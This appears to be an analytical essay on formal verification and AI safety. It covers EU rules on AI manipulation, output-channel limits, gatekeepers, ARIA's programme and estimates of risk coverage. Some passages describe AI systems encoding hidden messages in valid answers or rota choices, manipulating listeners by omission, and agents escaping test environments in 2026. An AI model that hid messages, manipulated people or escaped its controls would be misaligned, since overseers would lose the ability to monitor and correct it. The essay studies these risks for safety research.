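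*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The seller hides that the deadline is false, but the customer knows the seller wants a sale. The doctor may hide something too, such as having mentioned the patient's daughter because appeals to family tend to work. Both can therefore be covert to some degree. The simplest way to measure covertness is to ask people what they noticed, but the listeners in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed false claims.

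Testing for harm gives the right answer for the doctor, since quitting will probably lengthen the patient's life. It gives the wrong answer for the seller if the customer loves the sofa and couldn't have bought it for less, because the deadline was still false but did her no harm. To judge harm, a checker would also have to know what she would have done without the message.

The fourth definition depends on whether listeners would approve of the influence if they knew how it worked and had time to think it over. Most patients would thank the doctor and most customers would resent the seller, so this definition fits the two cases best. It is also the furthest from anything a program can compute. Asking listeners afterwards isn't a reliable test, because a persuasive system can change their opinion of the conversation as well as of the sofa. Asking beforehand avoids that problem. A patient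 could sign a request for the clinic's chatbot to press him about smoking every week, and a checker could confirm the signature, but he would be approving messages he hadn't read.

A checker can decide the narrower question of whether the seller's statement is true. Given the shop's price schedule, it can test whether the sofa costs more at 00:01 than at 23:59. But if the seller raised the price by £1 at midnight, the statement would pass and the customer would feel the same pressure to hurry.

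### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation by AI systems. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and requires a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

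1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

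The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this link as a fifth condition.

This wording draws on three of the four definitions, but the ban depends mostly on harm. It covers distortion that nobody intended, and the guidelines note that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone wanting it to. It also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the influence doesn't have to be covert. Significant harm, however, is essential. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part I*, a law firm's summary, lists a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking as lawful, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

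The ban would therefore allow a chatbot to give the doctor's open warning. It would probably also not cover a chatbot that invented the sofa deadline, since one hasty purchase is hardly significant harm. An older EU directive on unfair commercial practices covers that case better, because it prohibits sellers from rushing customers by falsely stating that an offer is available only for a very limited time, whether or not the harm is significant. This rule is narrower than the AI Act's ban, and a program could check its most important part.

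A court can interpret "materially", "appreciably" and "significant" case by case, but a program needs thresholds. Even with thresholds, condition 3 depends on what a particular person would otherwise have decided. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of listeners who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. That is good evidence of an effect on the group, but it doesn't identify which listeners would have changed their minds anyway.

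### Narrowing the channel

Developers can specify much more if they restrict what a system may say. The easiest rule to check is a required disclosure, such as a fixed opening sentence telling users they are talking to an AI system. The AI Act requires providers to inform users of this, and the European Commission says visible labels reduce the risk of deception. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found labelled messages to be less persuasive.

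A clinic could also require every factual claim to be a word-for-word quotation from an approved leaflet. A checker can verify that the quotations match the leaflet, but not that the selection is fair. The chatbot could quote ten true sentences about lung cancer and none about treatments for nicotine addiction.

Limits on length and speed are just as easy to check, and the 2026 experiments suggest they work. Limits of about 50 words per message and a minute and a half between messages removed the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters. But those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, and a future model might move them further in 50 words. The limits would also slow down a chatbot giving good medical advice.

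A fixed menu of replies is stricter. Suppose doctors approve eight replies and the chatbot can send only those. The doctors have approved every message, but the chatbot still chooses which one to send each turn. Over ten turns it can produce 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 different sequences, far more than the doctors could review. Information theorists measure this freedom in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. Each reply conveys up to 3 bits, so ten turns convey up to 30.

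### Answers that are both correct and unique

A system could also influence people through its choice among valid answers. The depot rota has 386 versions that satisfy conditions 1 to 5, so the choice of rota can convey more than 8 bits. An AI system could encode one letter of a hidden message in each week's rota, and every rota would pass the checker.

To prevent this, Ammann proposes requiring proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer would be. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit. The manager could make the rota unique by asking for the valid one that comes first alphabetically. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice of answer can carry.

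The one-bit limit applies only to the content of a single answer. A system might convey more by answering some questions faster than others, and it could convey up to a hundred bits by answering a hundred questions. One bit can also do a lot of damage. If people ask the system to certify that a bank is solvent, it could start a panic by declining to do so.

The argument doesn't carry over to prose. Nobody can define the correct letter to a smoker, and there are countless good ones. If a 294-word message had just two acceptable words at each position, it would have 2²⁹⁴ versions, and the choice among them could convey 294 bits. A rule could allow only one answer by requiring the shortest text that contains an approved warning, but that text is the warning itself, so the chatbot could send nothing else.

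### A model of the listener

Ammann's proposals are partly meant for AI systems that are unsafe to talk to directly because they might exploit human psychology. One commenter, who had done part of a PhD on programs that write other programs, asked her how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that a system won't exploit it. If she would use such systems only for tasks with provably correct and unique solutions, the commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work those tasks would cover.

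The loosest model of a listener allows any message to lead to any action, so a gatekeeper using it would have to block even "good morning". A tighter model needs a limit on listeners' reactions that no listener ever exceeds, and experiments don't establish one. For example, an average shift of 13 points doesn't rule out that one listener in a thousand will give up a lifelong conviction.

Another commenter suggested building into the model the assumption that people are psychologically safe from any attack of fewer than N bits, and letting each person use the system only a limited number of times. This assumption is exact, but nobody knows a safe value for N. Twenty bits are enough to choose among 1,048,576 messages, and the assumption would have to hold for the worst of those messages and the most vulnerable listener. The commenter added that N probably depends on the length of time, because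 a thousand bits in a minute are more dangerous than a thousand in a year.

Ammann doesn't recommend her approach for chatbots, because she thinks natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. Another supporter suggested that, until researchers solve alignment, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals people agreed on beforehand. Such a system could design a bridge but not discuss it with anyone. A critic replied that it could still manipulate people indirectly, for example by leaving out information.

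## Are the most consequential decisions the least formalizable?

A program can check the design of a bridge far more thoroughly than the arguments about whether to build one. Some people think that, in general, the more a decision matters, the less it can be formalized. If they are right, formal guarantees will mostly cover minor tasks, however good the tools become.

### An old idea about management

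The idea comes from research on management. A Pearson book lists Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) among the works that distinguish routine, well-defined decisions from novel, ill-structured and highly consequential ones. Textbooks still teach the distinction. OpenStax explains that people can state the rules and criteria for a "programmed" decision clearly enough to teach them to someone else, while "nonprogrammed" decisions generally rest on poorly defined criteria.

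*The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976) studied 25 decision processes in organisations. According to a summary on the blog Value Investing World (2007), management science models had changed routine work at the lower and middle levels but had almost no influence at the top, where better methods were most needed.

As an argument about formal specification, the idea looks like this:

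1. Consequential decisions tend to be novel, to have long-lasting effects, to face opponents and to have contested aims.
2. Each of these features removes something that a formal specification needs.
3. So the more consequential a decision is, the less people can formalize it.

Suppose a government has to decide whether to defend an ally against an invasion. The crisis is unlike earlier ones, so nobody can list everything that might happen. Its effects may last for decades, far longer than any world model can predict. The invader will look for moves the government hasn't considered. Citizens also disagree about how many soldiers' lives the ally's independence is worth, so a program has no agreed aim to check a plan against.

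The management literature supports the argument less than it seems to, because it partly assumes the conclusion. A CUNY textbook calls decisions "nonprogrammed" when they are "unique and important", so every nonprogrammed decision is important by definition. Mintzberg and his co-authors chose to study strategic decisions, so their sample can't show how many important decisions are routine.

### When each feature gets in the way

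An unprecedented task can sometimes be formalized. Nobody had landed people on the Moon before 1969, but engineers could calculate the spacecraft's path because it obeyed the same laws of motion as everything else. A new case is hard to formalize only if it differs from earlier ones in a way that the world model leaves out. The invasion differs in this way because no equation predicts how a foreign leader will respond to a threat.

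Some long-lasting effects of a decision can be calculated, but those that depend on human behavior are hard to predict. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so a waste store will still hold about 75% of its plutonium-239 after 10,000 years. Physicists can't calculate whether someone will dig into the store before then. Human behavior is hard to predict over short periods too, as in elections.

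Opponents cause trouble when they can make moves that nobody listed, as Parnas argued about missile defence, but not in a game like poker.

Contested aims are harder to formalize, as the literature on wicked problems shows, but an authority can sometimes choose one. When a donated liver becomes available, it could go to the patient who will die soonest without it or to the one who will gain the most years of life. Since 2002 the United States has mainly prioritized the sickest patients, using a score based on blood tests that estimates each adult's risk of dying within three months. A program can check the ranking exactly. People still disagree about the aim, but doctors don't have to settle that each time a liver becomes available.

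So these features can prevent formalization, but high stakes alone do not. A mistake in the liver ranking can kill someone, yet the ranking is exact. Trivial decisions can also be hard to formalize. A family naming its dog has a contested aim and no criterion that a program could compute.

### One decision or a hundred million

The stakes also depend on whether we count single decisions or all decisions of one kind. Suppose a government makes one decision with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, while a country's train drivers brake for red signals 100 million times a year, with a one-in-a-million chance each time of an error that kills one person. The government's decision and a year of braking each cause 100 deaths on average. The government's decision is far more consequential than any single act of braking, so the argument looks right if we compare single decisions. But a year of braking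 is as consequential as the government's decision, and engineers can formalize the braking.

Repetition makes formalization cheaper per use. A specification and proof that cost $10 million would add only 10 cents to each of the year's 100 million stops. But a government could reasonably spend $10 million to protect 100 lives, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to formalizing its decision. Repetition helps more by revealing mistakes. Engineers can correct a specification after a near miss, but for a one-time decision there are no earlier cases to test it on.

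But repetition also multiplies any mistake that engineers miss. The original liver score underestimated the risk to many women, partly because it used creatinine, a waste product that women usually have less of in their blood. The United States didn't add points to correct this until 2023. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one faulty method to hundreds of thousands of people.

In both cases, officials chose a rule once, and that choice affected everyone the rule was later applied to. This suggests a more convincing version of the argument, which is that a program can check each case against a rule but can't check whether the rule was the right choice. Such choices are rare, have lasting effects, and often serve contested aims.

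### Counterexamples and missing cases

Braking, power dispatch and railway interlocking are counterexamples to the original argument. Many lives depend on them, and engineers have formalized large parts of all three. A defender could reply that engineers managed this only because people had already agreed what a safe railway or a reliable grid should do, and that someone still has to decide how much risk to accept. That is true, but a defender who says so accepts that a task can be both consequential and formal, and can now claim only that choosing the rule is hard to formalize.

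Another objection is that people tend to stop calling something a decision once there is a rule for it. Bank managers used to interview customers and decide who should get a loan. At banks where a formula now scores the applications, the manager only reports the result. Suppose there are 100 consequential tasks and people have formalized 60 of them. Someone who studies only what people still call decisions would see only the other 40 and conclude that important tasks can't be formalized.

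Some of those 40 may also be informal because few people have tried to formalize them. The summary of the 1976 paper says that researchers had neglected strategic decisions in favour of routine ones, which were easier to describe precisely. A defender can reply that neglect doesn't explain every case. Governments have paid for wargames and mathematical models of conflict for decades, and they still have no specification of a good decision about war.

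A third objection is that preventing a grave harm may require only a safety property on one narrow channel. The right dose of morphine depends on the patient's pain, which no program can compute. But if the patient receives morphine only through a pump, engineers can prove that the pump never delivers more than a set limit, such as 10 mg in any hour. If a nurse types 50 instead of 5, the pump rejects the entry. The proof rules out one potentially fatal error, though the pump can still give too little, and someone has to set a lower limit for a child.

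This works only where the harm has to pass through a channel that engineers can control. The government in the earlier example has no such channel, because a war could start from a misread radar signal, a careless speech or a late reply to an ultimatum.

### An index of what AI systems could learn

Labour economics offers some evidence about which jobs are hard to specify exactly. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) estimated how feasible it would be to train AI systems by reinforcement learning on 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and adjusts its behaviour according to the scores it receives.

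A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did the rating. It first decided whether each task needed a physical body. The tasks that did, 43.9% of those with a valid score, received zero. For the rest, the model gave marks from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply developers can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available digitally
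- how similar one instance of the task is to the next
- how short the chain of decisions is
- how quickly and specifically feedback arrives
- how easily software can operate the tools
- whether the task leaves a result that someone can inspect

If S is the average of the eight marks, the task's score is 100(S − 1)/9. An average mark of 5.5, for example, gives a score of 50. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on the important tasks. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76, and 47 occupations, including dishwashers, scored zero.

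Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink then matched these scores to 94.5 million job records. The average score was 37.0 for entry-level positions, 42.9 for mid-career positions and 34.2 for executives. Across pay deciles, the average rose from 34.2 in the lowest to 42.7 in the eighth, then fell to 39.0 in the highest.

Power plant operators, nuclear reactor operators and air traffic controllers scored above the median. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink explain that this work has verifiable outcomes, a limited set of actions and immediate feedback from instruments. Chief executives and musicians scored below the median because success in their work is often subjective and the setting is hard to simulate.

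The executives' low score fits the argument, but the other scores fit it less well. If higher stakes made tasks harder to formalize, and the index captured this, entry-level jobs should score highest, but they score only 2.8 points more than executives. Air traffic controllers and reactor operators also fit the argument poorly, since their mistakes could kill hundreds of people.

### Why the index is weak evidence

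The index measures whether AI systems could learn a task, which doesn't require a formal specification. The marks for verification allow for grading by other AI systems, and all eight dimensions count equally. A task with the lowest possible mark for verification and 7 for everything else would average 6.25 and score 58. That is above the average score of 52.0 for non-physical tasks, although nobody could reliably judge the quality of the work. Such cases are probably rare, because most marks tend to rise and fall together.

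Seniority is also a poor measure of stakes. A junior air traffic controller may be responsible for more lives than the head of a furniture company. Each position in the job records received the score of its occupation, so a trainee accountant and a senior one count the same. The averages therefore show which occupations executives tend to have, not how tasks differ between senior and junior people within an occupation.

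Stakes also influenced the ratings directly, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink instructed the model to account for the stakes that each occupation implies. In their example, drafting a letter should get a different score for a legal secretary than for a chief executive, whose letters are "high-stakes". The executives' low score may therefore partly reflect an assumption that high-stakes work is less formalizable, which is what the argument needs to prove. Two other language models produced very similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.97, but they followed the same instructions.

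Scoring physical tasks as zero distorts the comparison further. If half the tasks in a warehouse job are physical and the others average 60, the job scores 30. A desk job whose tasks all score 40 scores higher, although its tasks are harder to learn than the warehouse job's non-physical tasks.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with an older one that estimates whether language models could halve the time a task takes. The correlation is 0.912 for all tasks but only 0.379 for non-physical ones. When people instead of a language model supplied the older index's ratings, excluding physical tasks lowers the correlation from 0.854 to −0.102. Much of the agreement came from physical tasks, which score low on both indices.

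They don't repeat the comparison by seniority or pay for non-physical tasks alone, so it isn't clear whether executives would still come last. Monitoring and control jobs still score high for training and low on the older index. Editors, writers and physicists show the opposite pattern, though an editor's mistakes are seldom fatal.

The answer also depends on which factors are rated. Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) rates about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four factors, including how much data is available and how much people's performance varies, and ranks managers among the workers most exposed to automation. But one of the factors, tacit knowledge (what people know but can't easily put into words), rises with pay. Better-paid work may therefore be harder to specify even where AI systems can learn it.

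### Could someone write a manual?

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach*, use a test that is closer to formal specification. They divided O\*NET's tasks into 23,850 pieces of work and had three language models rate each one separately for cognitive complexity, physical difficulty and regulation. The cognitive scale depends on what a manual for the work could contain:

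| Level | What a manual could contain | Share of US working time |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing, because what to do is obvious | 6.4% |
| C1 | A complete procedure | 44.6% |
| C2 | Guidelines that leave room for judgement | 42.7% |
| C3 | Advice to consult a specialist | 6.3% |
| C4 | Nothing yet, because the worker is creating the method | 0.1% |

About half of working time is therefore spent on tasks that are obvious or have a complete procedure. A manual for people is still looser than a formal specification, since a cleaner's manual can include an instruction to leave a room tidy without defining "tidy". The line between C1 and C2 is also the least certain part of the scale. It accounted for 47% of the models' disagreements about cognitive complexity and affected 18% of all pieces of work.

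The results suggest that leaving out physical work excludes much of the work that people can specify. Tasks at C0 or C1 make up 81% of the time spent on work that involves handling objects, compared with 34% of the time spent on purely digital work. Most of these physical tasks score zero on the reinforcement-learning index, so it can't show how precisely people could specify them.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also warn of "prestige conflation", the tendency of language models to rate a task as difficult because the occupation has high status. A surgeon dictating notes after an operation, for example, is doing transcription. They instructed the models to guard against this, but their definition of C3 includes high-stakes decisions under genuine uncertainty, so this scale, too, partly ties difficulty to stakes by definition.

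Working time is a poor measure of stakes. People spend only 0.1% of it on acts that need a person to take moral or legal responsibility, such as sentencing a defendant or authorizing soldiers to use force. A judge may take ten minutes to impose a ten-year sentence. A formal specification may not be enough to automate such acts. Even if everyone agreed on an exact formula for sentences, the law could still require a judge to pass them.

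In a pilot, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rated the consequences of failure from trivial to catastrophic, but they left this scale out of the final taxonomy. One reason was that a likely minor failure and an unlikely disaster could receive the same rating. Another was that serious consequences might speed up the use of AI where it makes fewer mistakes than people. They report a correlation of 0.31 between the consequences of failure and physical difficulty, but give no figure for consequences and cognitive complexity, which would be more relevant to the argument. A fair test would also need different people to rate consequences and complexity, so that a task's importance didn't influence how hard it seemed to specify.

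## How much of the risk lies outside formal reach

### What supporters claim

Supporters of formal guarantees for AI differ widely in how much they claim. Tegmark and Omohundro made the largest claim in 2023, that proofs checked by secure hardware are the only hope of reliably controlling AI systems more capable than people, because "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". But a very capable system might find something the world model left out.

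Omohundro later put the argument differently. He thinks a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit whatever flaws remain, though he doesn't think proofs make safety easy. His argument is a reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that people can produce them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that advanced AI needs quantitative guarantees, but they accept that their architecture may not be the only way to get them. Researchers might instead extract a readable policy from a trained neural network and check that policy.

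Ammann makes a still narrower claim, about AI systems that are too dangerous to use directly but can't yet discover and exploit new physics. She thinks the approach suits these systems in domains that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular people do, unless individual differences average out.

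Electricity demand shows how individual choices can average out. Suppose each of a million households has a 1% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, independently of the others. Nobody knows which households will do it, but the total will almost certainly be between 9,500 and 10,500. The calculation fails if the households are all watching the same football match and put the kettle on at half-time. Averaging also doesn't help when a decision depends on one minister.

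Ammann expects these narrow uses to add up. The same workflow could produce many applications, and securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue person or AI system could do. Proofs could also help rivals who don't trust each other. For example, a company might prove that its computers had stayed below an agreed limit on training without revealing what it had trained.

### What sceptics say

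Andrew Dickson thinks that most or all of the AI threats people worry about most are too hard to model. Besides DNA synthesis, he discusses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its landing software was free of certain bugs, but the proof didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

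Software flaws could account for a larger share of the risk from AI, because nobody was trying to hack the Mars landers, while an AI system trying to cause harm might look for such flaws first. But the landers still show why a count of verified programs is a poor measure of the remaining risk.

Dickson also argues that proofs about physical outcomes would be so valuable that, if they were practical, we would already have examples. Omohundro accepts this as some evidence against his view, but replies that AI is making proofs much easier to produce and that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify. Recent progress in mathematics supports his first point, but mathematical proofs don't require a model of the physical world, as proofs about physical outcomes do.

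Zac Hatfield-Dodds accuses advocates of changing the subject. They talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about general AI systems that are here or coming soon when arguing that guarantees matter. He admits that different people often make the two arguments. Ammann makes both and connects them with her argument about infrastructure, which works only if much of the risk from general AI passes through systems that engineers can secure.

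In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem to the gap between the model and the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at some tasks, so some risks will need another remedy. He still likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches.

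One of his objections is weaker. He supports monitoring systems while they run, but says a real guarantee would make this pointless. If the guarantee is relative to a model, though, monitoring is still useful for checking that model. Another supporter of the approach compares it to one slice of Swiss cheese among several, with each slice covering some of the others' holes, and concedes that "guaranteed" is then a misleading name.

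### A bet about a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, propose projects to advance or demonstrate the approach. One is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux" and bet that nobody would try it or that the attempt would fail. He staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a supporter, on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has formally verified that a lock design can't be mechanically picked and has made at least three matching locks.
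- If the locks exist, experts who have seen the design can try to pick them until the end of 2027. Hatfield-Dodds wins if someone succeeds, and the supporter wins if credible attempts fail.
- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick them, each side gives half its stake to charity.

In a later, undated note, the supporter put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. The supporter did not concede and was still unsure how much AI could speed up the work. At these odds, ignoring the charity outcome, the bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, so accepting it did not require much confidence.

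If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody made the lock in time, that will be evidence about how quickly such projects get going, but only weak evidence about whether they are possible. It would be more informative if somebody made the lock and an expert picked it.

The proof would also need a definition of picking. One commenter asked whether that would include using a fake key with pressure sensors and cuts that change depth electronically. Omohundro's answer is to separate the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing an attacker can reach contains information about the right key. This design could defeat many picking tools without the proof having to list them, as long as the model of the lock includes every way the information could leak.

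### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to test the approach on a larger scale. Its original 2024 thesis suggested early demonstrations in balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating capacity in 5G mobile networks. ARIA wanted at least one organisation to put a system with a gatekeeper into everyday use, which would have answered the objections that such systems can't work and that nobody would adopt them.

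The programme has since changed course twice. First, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI systems for the work and put the money into tools for modelling and proof instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who was running the programme, explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

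ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software guides physical operations such as a power grid, and made cybersecurity its priority. First-round projects could continue as scheduled. ARIA again cited the pace of AI as the reason. It had hoped the programme would show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chat service. That would have reduced risk most if developers had kept the most dangerous systems from the public, but ARIA concluded that they hadn't. It also judged that cybersecurity needed guarantees most urgently.

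The updated thesis of May 2026 adds that countries have become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers for powerful AI. ARIA still wants to return to physical systems as its tools improve. An appendix lists 39 examples of possible applications in seven groups:

- security-critical software
- concurrent and distributed computing
- computer hardware
- control of machines, including medical devices and aircraft
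- planning of operations, including power dispatch and hospital triage
- scientific modelling, including epidemics and climate
- combining data from different sources, such as health records

The list still includes all four of the original areas, but not persuasion or military strategy. It is a list of ambitions, though, so including hospital triage doesn't mean that anyone knows how to specify good triage.

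Since 4 September 2026, ARIA has been accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they build.

ARIA did not say that it made the change because grids or supply chains had proved impossible to specify, so the change doesn't support Dickson's view. But ARIA also gave up a test that could have counted against his view, since a grid running under a proved guarantee would have been the kind of example he says is missing. Dalrymple said feedback comes much faster in information technology. This makes software a sensible place to start when time is short, whether or not it is easier to specify.

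### A missing number

A commenter asked Ammann how much valuable work her approach could cover. The nearest published figure was already in ARIA's original thesis, though it doesn't really answer the question. ARIA hoped that AI systems with guarantees could deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI while researchers worked towards making advanced AI safe in general.

The 5% comes from a simple model of whether rivals would agree to use the most capable AI only with guarantees. In the model, people currently expect using AI this way to earn 3% of the profit from unconstrained AI. After a successful programme they would expect 6%, and the true figure would be 20%. These percentages are assumptions and don't measure how many tasks can be specified.

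An activity's share of economic value can also differ greatly from its share of risk. DNA synthesis machines bring in a tiny part of the world's income, but a gate that stopped them from making pathogens might prevent a pandemic.

### How to build an estimate

An estimate of the risk covered could start with a list of pathways by which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Let sᵢ be pathway i's share of the total risk, so that the shares add up to 1. Let pᵢ be the chance that a gate with a formal checker would stop a catastrophe on that pathway. The share of the risk covered is then

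C = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

The figures in this table are invented to show how the calculation works. "Misjudged research" means that people wrongly conclude from safety research that an AI system is safe.

| Pathway | Share of risk | Chance of stopping it (supporter) | Risk covered | Chance of stopping it (sceptic) | Risk covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
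| Biology | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Infrastructure | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Persuasion | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Misjudged research | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.38** | | **0.15** |

The supporter would say that 62% of the risk lies outside formal reach, and the sceptic 85%. Both could reasonably want to build the gates and have other protection too.

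Better proofs can't raise the total much if the shares are right. Even if gates on the first three pathways never failed, the supporter's total would rise only to 0.63. The shares matter just as much. If they were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the supporter's chances would give a total of about 0.24. Past failures provide an estimate of the share of Mars missions lost to software, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the shares of AI risk have to come from judgement.

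Each chance in the table also combines the answers to several questions. For cyberattacks, the supporter might think there is a 75% chance that a gate is in place and nobody can get around it. If so, there might be a 90% chance that the specification rules out the attack, and then a 90% chance that the world model holds. Multiplying these gives about 0.6. If the sceptic agrees about the specification and the model but thinks gates are only half as likely to be in place, the result is about 0.3, the sceptic's figure in the table. The two would then disagree about adoption rather than about what people can formalize.

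In several incidents in 2026, AI agents left their test environments and reached outside systems. Engineers could have specified the boundary these agents crossed, for example as a list of permitted network addresses. Such a specification helps only if someone builds a gate that enforces it and can't be bypassed. Fading hopes for an international agreement on gatekeepers therefore matter for the estimate, even though they don't make any task harder to specify.

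The formula can make the total too high because it treats the pathways as separate, when an attacker blocked by a gate on one may try another. In the supporter's column, gates on the first three pathways stop 35% of the risk. Suppose half of that moves to persuasion, where gates stop only 5% of it. About 17% of the original risk then gets through, and the total falls from 38% to about 21%. The total also overstates what gates add if ordinary security would have stopped some of the same attacks.

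The formula can also underestimate the total if Ammann is right about infrastructure. A system that people wrongly judged safe might still need to break into other computers to do serious harm. If that were true in half of such cases, and gates stopped 60% of the break-ins, the chance for misjudged research would be at least 0.3 instead of 0.1. The supporter's total would rise from 0.38 to 0.42 without any progress in specifying good research.
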